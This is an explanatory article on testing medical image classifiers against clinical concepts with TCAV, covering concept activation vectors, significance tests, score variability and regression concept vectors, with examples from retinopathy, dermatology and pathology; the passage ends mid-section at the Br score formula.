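# Testing medical image classifiers against clinical concepts: TCAV and related methods

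## What does it mean to explain an image classifier in medical concepts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In medicine, the picture may be a photograph of the retina, a magnified view of a mole, a chest X-ray or a slide of tumour tissue, and the label may be a diagnosis or a grade of severity. Most classifiers are now deep neural networks, which learn their rules from thousands of labelled images, and nobody can read those rules off the finished network. Concept-based explanation methods describe a network's behaviour in words that clinicians already use, such as "haemorrhage" or "irregular border". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

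### From a photograph to a grade

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye (the fundus) and grade the damage from 0 to 4. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, trained networks to do this grading. One of these networks, DenseNet-121, is the example here.

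The network receives a fundus photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies neighbouring values by a set of weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new grid. The next layer does the same to that grid, and so on through the network. The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are called its activations. In DenseNet-121, the last layer before the output reduces the photograph to 1,024 activations.

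The output layer then computes one score per grade. For grade $k$ it takes a weighted sum of the 1,024 activations $a_j$ and adds a constant:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j$$

This score is called the logit. A final formula turns the five logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the grade with the largest logit.

A gradient is the rate at which a logit changes when a value earlier in the chain changes slightly. If raising the 300th activation by 0.01 raises the logit for grade 2 by 0.02, the gradient at that activation is 2. In the last layer before the output, the gradient is the weight $w_{kj}$, which is the same for every photograph. In earlier layers it varies between photographs because of the non-linear functions in between. One can also compute the gradient of the logit with respect to a single input pixel.

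The network's design does not assign the 300th activation, or any other, to microaneurysms. Training adjusts the weights until the grades are right, and any internal code that achieves this will do. A lesion may affect hundreds of activations, and a single activation may rise for small haemorrhages, vessel crossings and dust on the lens. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that, because the activations have no meaning of their own, nobody can simply look up whether the output layer uses a given piece of information. The activations can also encode information that no ophthalmologist would look for. Glocker and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks predicted a patient's age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from fundus photographs.

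Kim and colleagues describe explaining a classifier as translating between two spaces. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second, and they consider only linear functions. In practice, this means looking for a concept along a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many activations, rather than in any single activation. They concede that such a translation may fail for some images and can never cover every concept a person might have.

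### Heatmaps and concept explanations

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel, $\partial z_k / \partial x_{a,b}$, as brightness over the image. Grad-CAM, a popular variant that Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) review in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, uses the activations of a chosen layer. It averages the gradient over each grid of activations to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

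Suppose the heatmap for our photograph highlights an area beside a blood vessel. That area may contain a haemorrhage, a hard exudate and a slight blur from the camera. The map shows the location but not which of these the network responded to. Storås and Sundgaard list this among the limits of heatmaps. Another limit they list is that each map covers only one image, so someone has to look through many maps to understand the network as a whole.

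People also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and used accuracy on uncaptioned pictures to estimate whether each network depended more on the picture or on the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers and asked them which mattered more to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the share who felt very confident was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. The study tested lay people on two kinds of map and three classes of object, so the figure does not carry over to radiologists, but it is a poor result for a tool meant to communicate. Heatmaps can still help by pointing a doctor to a suspicious spot, even if they reveal little about how the network works. In a study that Salahuddin and colleagues cite, ten ophthalmologists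 graded diseased eyes more accurately with the maps than without.

For a concept explanation, the user names a property, such as haemorrhage, and the method estimates whether the logit for a grade responds to it across all the images of that grade. TCAV gives a single number for each concept and class. The result doesn't show where in an image the property matters, but it describes the class as a whole in terms that the user can compare with a textbook. A concept test covers only the concepts on the user's list, whereas a heatmap may highlight a camera artefact that nobody suspected.

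Explanations differ in two independent ways. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it describes patterns over a whole class or dataset. It is post hoc if a separate method produces it from an existing network, and built-in if the network produces it as part of making its prediction. Saliency maps are local and post hoc, TCAV is global and post hoc, and a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named findings first and derives the grade from them, has a built-in explanation. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) caution in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that a deep network with a built-in explanation is still mostly a black box, unlike a short decision tree that a person can follow from top to bottom, and that its explanations need checking like any others.

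Post hoc methods are of practical interest because hospitals and manufacturers mostly already have trained networks that perform well.

### What counts as a clinical concept

Retinopathy is the favourite test case because published criteria define its grades by visible lesions. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) sets out the international scale roughly as follows.

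| Grade | Name | Defining findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | None |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only (tiny bulges in capillaries) |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | Microaneurysms, dot or blot haemorrhages, hard exudates (fatty deposits) or cotton wool spots (pale patches of damaged nerve fibre), short of grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Any of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; definite venous beading in two or more; prominent intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (irregular small vessels within the retina) in one or more |
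| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the vitreous (the gel that fills the eye) or just in front of the retina |

Storås and Sundgaard used six findings as their concepts: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates (another name for cotton wool spots), microvascular abnormalities and new vessels. This is a simplification, because grade 3 in the table depends on how many haemorrhages there are and in how many quadrants, which a concept that is only present or absent cannot express.

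The boundaries between grades also vary by protocol. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a screening study from Oslo, includes dot haemorrhages in grade 1, where Cleland's table has only microaneurysms. The Scottish protocol in the same table also allows haemorrhages and hard exudates at its first grade. *Diagnostics, treatment and monitoring of diabetic eye disease (Update 2026)* (2026), German-language guidance that still uses the international scale, limits the moderate grade to 20 microaneurysms and haemorrhages per quadrant. So before calling a network wrong for responding to haemorrhages at grade 1, it is worth checking which protocol was used to label its training images.

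*Federated and Transfer Learning Methods for the Classification of Melanoma* gives the ABCDE rule for a suspicious mole: asymmetry, irregular border, several colours, a diameter above 6 mm, and change over time. Change over time can't be used as a concept for a network that is given a single photograph. Dermatologists who examine a mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, also look for finer structures, such as an irregular pigment network, irregular streaks at the edge and a bluish-white veil. Tests on dermoscopic images more often use these structures as concepts.

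In tumour tissue, pathologists judge how large the cell nuclei are, how much they vary in size and shape, and how coarse their texture looks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds other structures that a pathologist would recognise, including necrosis (dead tissue), glands with sieve-like holes, infiltrating immune cells and dividing cells. Nuclear size has to be measured because every nucleus has one, whereas a retinal lesion such as a haemorrhage is either present or absent.

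### Concepts that have nothing to do with the disease

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a trained network before or during its use on patients, will want to test for a second kind of concept, the shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but isn't a sign of the disease. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, on skin cancer diagnosis, calls networks that depend on shortcuts "Clever Hans", after the horse that appeared to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture.

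The plainest examples come from dermatology. Doctors place a ruler beside a lesion or mark it with surgical ink when it worries them, so both are associated with malignancy in archived images. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* reports a finding by Narla and colleagues that algorithms more often classify images with rulers as malignant. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, using three image sets of 130 lesions each. Winkler said in Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) that the markings raised the melanoma scores of benign moles and, with them, the false-positive rate. According to the study's abstract, the network was approved as a medical device for the European market.

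The scanner or the hospital can play the same role. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained to identify the hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from one system, 8,386 of 8,388 from another and 737 of 771 from a third, and the small markers that show left and right on the film were especially influential. Because the network was trained to identify the hospital system, the result shows only that the X-rays contain enough information to do so, not that a network trained for another task would use that information. Some evidence suggests that this can happen, however. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that COVID-19 detectors were accurate on X-rays from the sources used in training but poor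 on those from new sources, and they point to differences in machines and patient positioning.

Patient sex, age and race are harder to categorize. Some diseases are more common in one sex or age group, so a network that responds to such an attribute may have learned a shortcut or a legitimate risk factor, and the images alone are not enough to tell which.

### Decoding, sensitivity and reliance

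"Does the network use this concept?" can mean three things. It can ask whether the concept can be decoded from the activations, whether the output is sensitive to the direction that represents the concept, or whether the network relies on the concept, meaning that the output would change if the concept alone changed in the image. These questions have different answers, and much of the dispute over concept tests comes from answering one of them and reporting the result as an answer to another.

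The usual tool for decoding a concept is a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to predict the concept from a layer's activations. Probes succeed very often. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks for chest X-rays, retinopathy and skin disease all carried significant information about age, race and sex, though they were trained to predict disease. Glocker and colleagues use a toy problem, in which coloured shapes lie on a plane, to explain why a classifier need not use the information a probe can decode. For example, suppose there are two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and colour depends on whether $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, while shape depends on whether $x_1 - x_2$ is. A probe can then predict shape perfectly, but a colour classifier with the score $x_1 + x_2$ makes no use of it. Adding 1 to $x_1$ and subtracting 1 from $x_2$ moves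 along the shape direction without changing the score, so the classifier's sensitivity to shape is zero even though shape is fully decodable.

Something similar happens in real images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (not the Kim who developed TCAV) studied six large pretrained networks on 230,697 chest X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026). They measured how well a probe could decode each of 24 patient attributes. Then they subtracted the attribute's linear trace from the activations, retrained a linear classifier for findings such as oedema, and recorded how far its accuracy fell. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probe decoded sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but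 removing it reduced the classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute. Across all 24 attributes, the rank correlation between how well the probe decoded an attribute and how far accuracy fell without it was weak.

That is good evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a concept that can be decoded from its activations. It is weaker evidence about whether the classifier relied on sex, and the team itself calls its measure associational. The classifier was retrained after the subtraction and could have compensated by using other activations. A more flexible, non-linear probe also still recovered sex from what remained, scoring 0.97.

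Trying to decode a concept from a network's activations is most useful to an auditor when it fails. If a careful probe cannot find microaneurysms anywhere in a retinopathy network, the network is unlikely to be separating grade 0 from grade 1 the way an ophthalmologist does, although it may encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. If the probe succeeds, the concept is a candidate for further testing, and the auditor should check how well the same probe does on an untrained network, a baseline that Glocker and colleagues include.

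An auditor would want a sensitivity test to show whether a concept raises or lowers the classifier's score for each grade, so that they could compare the result with the clinical criteria. They would also want some assurance that an arbitrary direction inside the network would not have scored as well. TCAV addresses this question by measuring the effect of a small step inside the network, along a direction learned from example images. The step may not correspond to any photograph that a camera could take.

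The important question for a patient is whether the classifier relies on a concept, and an auditor would want to know the size of the effect as well as its direction. For example, the auditor might count how many harmless moles the classifier reclassifies as melanoma when someone draws beside them in ink. This experiment is easy, because one can photograph the mole, mark the skin and photograph it again. Testing a haemorrhage is much harder, because someone has to add it to a retinal photograph or erase it without changing anything else. For a patient's sex, it is not clear what the altered photograph should look like.

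## How is a concept activation vector computed and tested?

TCAV analyses a trained network without changing its weights. Suppose the network grades retinopathy, the concept is haemorrhage and the class is grade 2. The analyst first uses example images to find a direction in activation space that represents haemorrhage. Then, for each grade 2 photograph, the analyst computes whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the grade 2 logit, and counts the photographs for which it would rise.

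### From example images to a vector

The example set consists of positive images, which show haemorrhages, and negative images, usually a random selection of other photographs. Neither kind has to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to test which concepts matter to a network's "dumbbell" class, and "arms" ranked highest.

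The analyst then picks a layer $l$ and runs every example image $x$ through the network up to that layer to get its activations $f_l(x)$. An intermediate layer usually produces a stack of grids, which the analyst flattens into one list. A layer with 512 grids of 14 by 14 values gives a list of 100,352 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A linear classifier, often logistic regression or a support vector machine, learns to separate the positive points from the negative ones. Training finds a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ tends to be positive for activations $a$ from images with haemorrhages and negative for the others. The points where $w \cdot a + b = 0$ form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it, pointing to the side with the haemorrhages. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a unit vector $v_C^l$, the concept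 activation vector (CAV) for concept $C$ at layer $l$. A quicker method, difference of means, subtracts the average of the negative points from the average of the positive points and needs no classifier.

In a space with so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any fifty or a hundred points, whatever the images show. Two random sets of images therefore also yield a CAV, and perfect accuracy on the training images is no evidence that the layer encodes haemorrhages. Accuracy on images not used in training is much better evidence. Kim and colleagues held out a test set a third the size of the training set. Their classifiers did well on colours at every layer, but did better on objects and people at later layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) used only CAVs whose classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out images.

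One can also check what a CAV has picked up by sorting images by how closely their activations line up with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO example images. An ophthalmologist could do the same with a haemorrhage CAV and a few hundred new photographs. If the top-ranked photographs are mostly dark or blurred and show no bleeding, the CAV is mislabelled.

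### From the vector to a score

Let $h_{l,k}$ stand for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the logit for class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of image $x$ is the directional derivative of this logit along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

The fraction gives the change in the logit per unit of length for a step of $\epsilon$ along the CAV. In practice, nobody needs to take the step. Standard software computes $\nabla h_{l,k}$, the list of gradients of the logit with respect to each activation in the layer, in one pass. Multiplying each gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding the products gives the sensitivity.

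The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images and the sensitivity is above zero for $n_k^{+}$ of them, the score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k}$$

In a small example, a layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The class has five images.

| Image | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
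|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.5) | 0.16 − 0.30 | −0.14 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.40 + 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.24 + 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.32 + 0.24 | 0.56 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means a step towards the concept raises the logit for almost every image of the class, and a score near 0 means it does so for almost none. A score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

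Now suppose a second concept has a sensitivity of 0.01 for all five images. Its TCAV score is 1.0 because all five sensitivities are positive. The first concept's average sensitivity is 0.372, about 37 times as large, but an auditor who ranked the concepts by TCAV score would put the second one first. A score of 1.0 means only that the sensitivity was positive for every image, though people easily read it as meaning that the concept is very important.

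Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for Captum, a software library that includes the method, explains that users can aggregate the sensitivities by sign or by magnitude. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* adds that they can also replace the gradient with another attribution method. Two studies that report "TCAV scores" may therefore have computed different things. Average magnitudes are comparable only within a layer, because the activations in one layer may be on a much larger scale than those in another.

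The choice of layer can also make the score uninformative. At the last layer of DenseNet-121 before the output, the gradient is the same list of weights for every photograph, so the sensitivity is the same too. It is positive for all photographs or for none, which means the score can only be 1 or 0. The same happens at any layer followed only by linear steps, such as averaging or weighted sums, up to the logit. Nicolson and colleagues left out the last convolutional layer of their networks for this reason.

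Averaging over repeated runs can hide the problem. If an analyst trains 500 CAVs at such a layer and 450 of them give a score of 1 and 50 give 0, the mean is 0.9. This looks as if the concept mattered for 90% of the photographs, but each CAV gave the same result for every photograph. Layers that are merely close to the output show a milder form of this problem. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) used a closely related score and found that its values moved steadily away from neutral towards the end of the network, which they attribute to the remaining layers becoming more nearly linear. This near-linearity partly explains why late layers give decisive-looking scores, and it is one reason to expect scores to differ between layers.

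### Relative vectors

Random images are poor negative examples when two concepts resemble each other. Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages are both red dots, so a classifier trained to separate either of them from random photographs may learn little more than to detect red dots. Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs for such cases, and used them in many of their tests, including those on diabetic retinopathy. The analyst trains the classifier on images of concept $C$ against images of concept $D$, or against a pool of several related concepts, and the resulting vector points from $D$ towards $C$.

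A relative score only compares one concept with another, so it has to be reported with the name of the comparison concept. Swapping $C$ and $D$ reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.6 for one concept becomes 0.4 for the other. The score also cannot show that both concepts raise the logit. Suppose a step towards microaneurysms raises the logit for grade 2 by 0.5 per unit and a step towards haemorrhages raises it by 0.8. With difference of means, and before scaling to unit length, the relative vector is the microaneurysm direction minus the haemorrhage direction, so the sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If this holds for every photograph, microaneurysms get a score of 0 even though they raise the grade 2 logit in all of them.

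### Testing the score against chance

Since any set of pictures yields a CAV, an analyst needs some protection against meaningless ones. Kim and colleagues keep the positive images, draw a new random set of negatives, train a new CAV and compute a new score. They repeat this many times, typically 500. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of the scores with 0.5. For $s$ runs with mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

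$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d / \sqrt{s}}$$

and the p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true mean were 0.5. They add a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test filtered it out.

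The number of runs appears in the formula, and the analyst chooses it. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The p-value then depends on the analyst's patience:

| Runs | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 4.47 | 0.00001 |

Adding runs to this test means drawing more often from a pool of random images, which takes only computing time and doesn't add information about the world as adding patients to a clinical trial does. For a given network and set of positive images, the true mean score will hardly ever be exactly 0.5, so enough runs will make nearly any concept significant. The p-value therefore mostly shows whether the analyst did enough runs to detect the difference from 0.5, however small. A report should give the mean and spread of the scores, which are more informative, along with the number of runs.

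The number of random sets varies a great deal in practice. The usage example in Kim and colleagues' published code sets it to 2. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, uses 10 random sets of 50 images for its zebra example, with a threshold of 0.05 and no correction, though it recommends one. "Dotted" fails the test there too, but with 10 runs the effect may only have been too small to detect. Dividing the threshold by two is a small correction for an audit. Testing six findings against five grades at a single layer takes 30 tests, which would put the threshold at about 0.0017.

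A worse problem, which more runs do not fix, is that a meaningless concept can pass the t-test. Suppose the fifty positive images are random photographs instead of haemorrhages. With difference of means, each CAV is the average of those fifty minus the average of a fresh random set. The first average is the same in all 500 runs, so the CAVs tend to point in similar directions, and their scores may well cluster around a value such as 0.8. The t-test would then give a significant result, because the mean score is far from 0.5 and the spread is small.

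A common variant of the test compares the concept's CAVs with random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs for the concept and build random CAVs by training each one to separate two sets of random images. They compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01. The mean score of the random CAVs serves as the baseline, which is safer than assuming 0.5, although they found that it is often very close to 0.5. But this test still compares averages, so the fifty random photographs would also pass it. Their average of 0.8 differs from the random average of 0.5, even if individual random CAVs often score 0.8 or 0.2.

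Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test to measure how often a meaningless vector would score at least as far from neutral as the concept does. They shuffle the "concept" and "not concept" labels among the example images, train a CAV on the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs that score at least as far from neutral as the real one. If 150 of 500 do, the p-value is 0.30. More shuffles make this figure more precise but do not push it towards zero.

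The tests were compared using concepts that should be unrelated to the class: colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect in every case, a false positive rate of 100%. The proposed method, which combines the permutation test with a different measure of sensitivity, had rates of 5% and 13%, and 0% after correction for multiple tests. For the shark, keeping TCAV's measure of sensitivity and changing only the test lowered the rate from 100% with the t-test to 80% with random vectors as the comparison and 60% with permutation.

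These percentages come from a handful of concepts at five layers of one network, and nobody knows whether the effects were actually false. Pfau and colleagues admit choosing the pairs because the pairs looked unrelated. GoogLeNet might well respond to texture in pictures of sharks, which show smooth skin and open water, and this could partly explain the remaining 60%. Still, a test that has never rejected anything in such a trial is of little use to an auditor, and the permutation test is easy enough to run instead.

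### How much the score varies from run to run

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next with the same network and concept. They analyse how this variation depends on the number of random images, $N$, while the positive images stay the same. This is the usual situation, since labelled examples of a concept are scarce and random images are easy to obtain.

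They measure a CAV's variability by summing the variances of its entries. For logistic regression, they assume that the CAV converges as the number of random images, $N$, grows, and prove, under some further technical conditions, that its variance then falls in proportion to $1/N$. Ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance, or about a third of the standard deviation. The variance of a single image's sensitivity also falls in proportion to $1/N$, because the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries.

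Their experiments cover images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with $N$ between 10 and 300, and the results roughly match the theory. At one layer of the image network ResNet-50, the variance of logistic regression CAVs fits the curve $7.71/N + 0.0999$. At 300 images the first term is 0.026, so the constant, which the theory does not predict, makes up most of the fitted variance. Difference of means comes closer to the theory at the same layer, with a fitted curve of $7.24/N + 0.0106$.

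In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the TCAV score stopped stabilizing at some point even as the CAV continued to stabilize. This happens because the score counts the signs of the sensitivities. In the example with two activations, image 4 has a sensitivity of −0.12. If new negatives turn the CAV from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.5, 0.87), the sensitivity of image 4 becomes 0.02, and the score jumps from 0.6 to 0.8. More random images make such a turn less likely. But if an image's sensitivity is zero at the limit, its sign remains random however precise the CAV becomes, and for any realistic $N$ the sign is almost as unstable when the sensitivity is very close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau call these images borderline points and attribute most of the remaining variance to them.

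How much the score varies between runs, on its scale from 0 to 1, depends on the case. At the ResNet-50 layer, the fitted curve for the variance levels off at 0.00134, a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is tolerable. In one layer of a small network that predicts income from census data, the curve for the concept "male", using support vector machines, levels off at 0.098. That is a standard deviation of 0.31, so a single run there is nearly useless.

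They therefore recommend using difference of means and as many random images as possible when a stable vector is needed, for example to remove a concept from a network. To get a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images over several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of runs. They add that the right numbers must be worked out separately for each network, layer and implementation.

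Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second half of this advice. Smaller runs produce noisier CAVs, which move the average score towards 0.5. Suppose that, with all the images in one run, the sensitivity of a photograph lies two standard deviations above zero. Under their model, in which the noise follows a normal distribution, the sign is positive 98% of the time. If the analyst splits the same images over 16 runs, the standard deviation in each run is four times as large, so the sensitivity lies only half a standard deviation above zero and the sign is positive 69% of the time. The average is steadier, but its value depends on how the analyst divided the images.

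They propose to train one CAV on everything and to replace the count of signs with a smooth one. Each image contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity due to the random choice of examples and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An image with a sensitivity of 0.01 and a $\tau$ of 0.05 then counts as 0.58 rather than 1. They interpret the result as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a different scaling, the smooth score has the same mean as the average over several runs and, by their calculation, about a third less variance.

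The smooth score reduces the influence of sensitivities so close to zero that their signs are nearly random, and it seems the better choice where the software allows it. However, it doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough example images, $\tau$ might shrink from 0.05 to 0.002, and the same sensitivity of 0.01 would then count as practically 1. This happens because dividing by the uncertainty measures confidence in the sign, which can be high even when the effect is tiny. An auditor who cares about size still has to report the sensitivities themselves. Neither paper's advice helps with a badly chosen set of positive images, which leads to a stable score for something other than the intended concept.

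### Experiments with a known answer

A stable and significant score could still misrepresent how the network classifies images. To check for this, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose behaviour they already knew, at least approximately. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. With no wrong captions, a network can classify every training picture correctly from the caption alone. As the share of wrong captions grows, relying on the caption causes more errors, so training increasingly favours using the picture itself.

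The TCAV scores used one CAV built from the pictures of each class and another built from captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. The scores closely followed each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, both this accuracy and the picture concept's score were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

This is decent evidence that TCAV can identify which of two cues a network relies on more when the cues are as different as a photograph and a printed word. But the experiment checks TCAV against the network's accuracy without captions, which is an indirect comparison because a network that can classify the picture alone may still use a caption when there is one. A picture of a cab with the caption "cucumber" would have been a more direct test. Clinical concepts are also much harder to tell apart. Haemorrhages and exudates,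 for example, often appear in the same eye, and no experiment with captions can show how well TCAV separates concepts that occur together.

The study in which 50 crowd workers read saliency maps used some of the same networks, those trained with either no wrong captions or only random ones. Each worker saw maps from a single network and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10. The overall figure was 52%, but in more than half of the conditions the ratings either did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong cue. Whenever one kind of map led to the right answer, the other kind did not.

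The lay workers in this experiment judged the saliency maps but never saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues themselves compared the scores with the accuracies. The experiment therefore did not test whether the same workers, or doctors, would have drawn the right conclusion from a bar chart of TCAV scores, although people often cite it as a win for TCAV over saliency maps.

Pfau and colleagues checked this more directly, using microscope images of lymph nodes. They raised the contrast of the cancerous images so that a network trained on the set could use contrast as a shortcut. Then they changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is barely visible, and recorded how much the network's prediction moved. A good measure of sensitivity should rank the images by the size of that movement. TCAV's sensitivities ranked pairs of images correctly 45% of the time at one layer and 68% to 70% at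 three later ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own measure, which takes a step of fixed length along the CAV, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the predicted probability, was correct 83% to 92% of the time.

A gradient can poorly predict the effect of even a very small change in the image. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TCAV, since Pfau and colleagues describe its measure as a cosine similarity, which keeps the sign of the gradient but discards its length, and so loses information about which images' outputs are most sensitive to the concept. TCAV is also meant to describe whole classes, not to rank single images. The design is still worth copying. An auditor who suspects a shortcut that software can add to an image, such as contrast, blur or compression, can measure its effect on the network's output directly and check whether the concept test agrees.

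## How are measured quantities such as nucleus size tested?

To use TCAV's binary procedure to test the average area of cell nuclei in a tissue patch, an analyst would have to pick a cut-off, say 60 square micrometres, and treat patches above it as positive examples. This would separate patches averaging 59 and 61 but treat patches averaging 61 and 120 as the same. A different cut-off would also give a different CAV.

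Eye doctors have a similar problem with retinopathy of prematurity, a disorder of the retinal blood vessels in babies born early. In "plus disease", the vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted, which influences the decision to treat. "Pre-plus" covers vessels that are abnormal but not enough to count as plus disease. Experts disagree about where patients fall on this continuous spectrum, as *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* notes, so a set of "plus" example images would depend on who chose the cut-off. One can measure the vessels instead. *SmartPlus*, a method for grading plus disease on a continuous index, computes how twisted a vessel is from how its curvature changes along its length, and averages vessel diameter over a fixed region around the optic disc.

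### From a classifier to a regression

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced TCAV's classifier with a linear regression. The analyst needs a set of images $x_j$, each with a measured value $c_j$, such as the average area of its nuclei. The analyst runs each image through the network up to layer $l$ and fits weights $w$ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors in

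$$c_j = w \cdot f_l(x_j) + \text{error}_j$$

Dividing $w$ by its length gives a unit vector, the regression concept vector (RCV). The predicted area rises fastest along this direction in activation space. The analyst can then use the RCV in place of a CAV to compute sensitivities and a TCAV score.

A regression also has its own measure of quality, the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (c_j - \hat{c}_j)^2}{\sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})^2}$$

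Here $\hat{c}_j$ is the predicted value and $\bar{c}$ is the average of the measured values. An $R^2$ of 0.6 means the regression accounts for 60% of the variance in nuclear area. Like the accuracy of a CAV's classifier, $R^2$ is informative only on images not used to fit the regression. On those images, it can fall below zero, which means predicting the average for every image would have done better.

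With a regression, unlike a concept classifier, an auditor could also estimate how much the network's output changes per unit of area. Because $w$ predicts the area in real units, a step of length 1 along the RCV raises the predicted area by the length of $w$. If that length is 50 square micrometres and the sensitivity is 0.2, the output rises by about 0.004 per square micrometre. This refers to predicted area, not the area in any actual picture, and an overfitted regression would get the length of $w$ wrong. But the estimate is much closer to what a pathologist would ask for than the share of positive sensitivities. Scaling the RCV to unit length discards the length of $w$, which the estimate requires.

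### The Br score

To summarize the sensitivities, Graziani and colleagues proposed bidirectional relevance, or Br:

$$\mathrm{Br} = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

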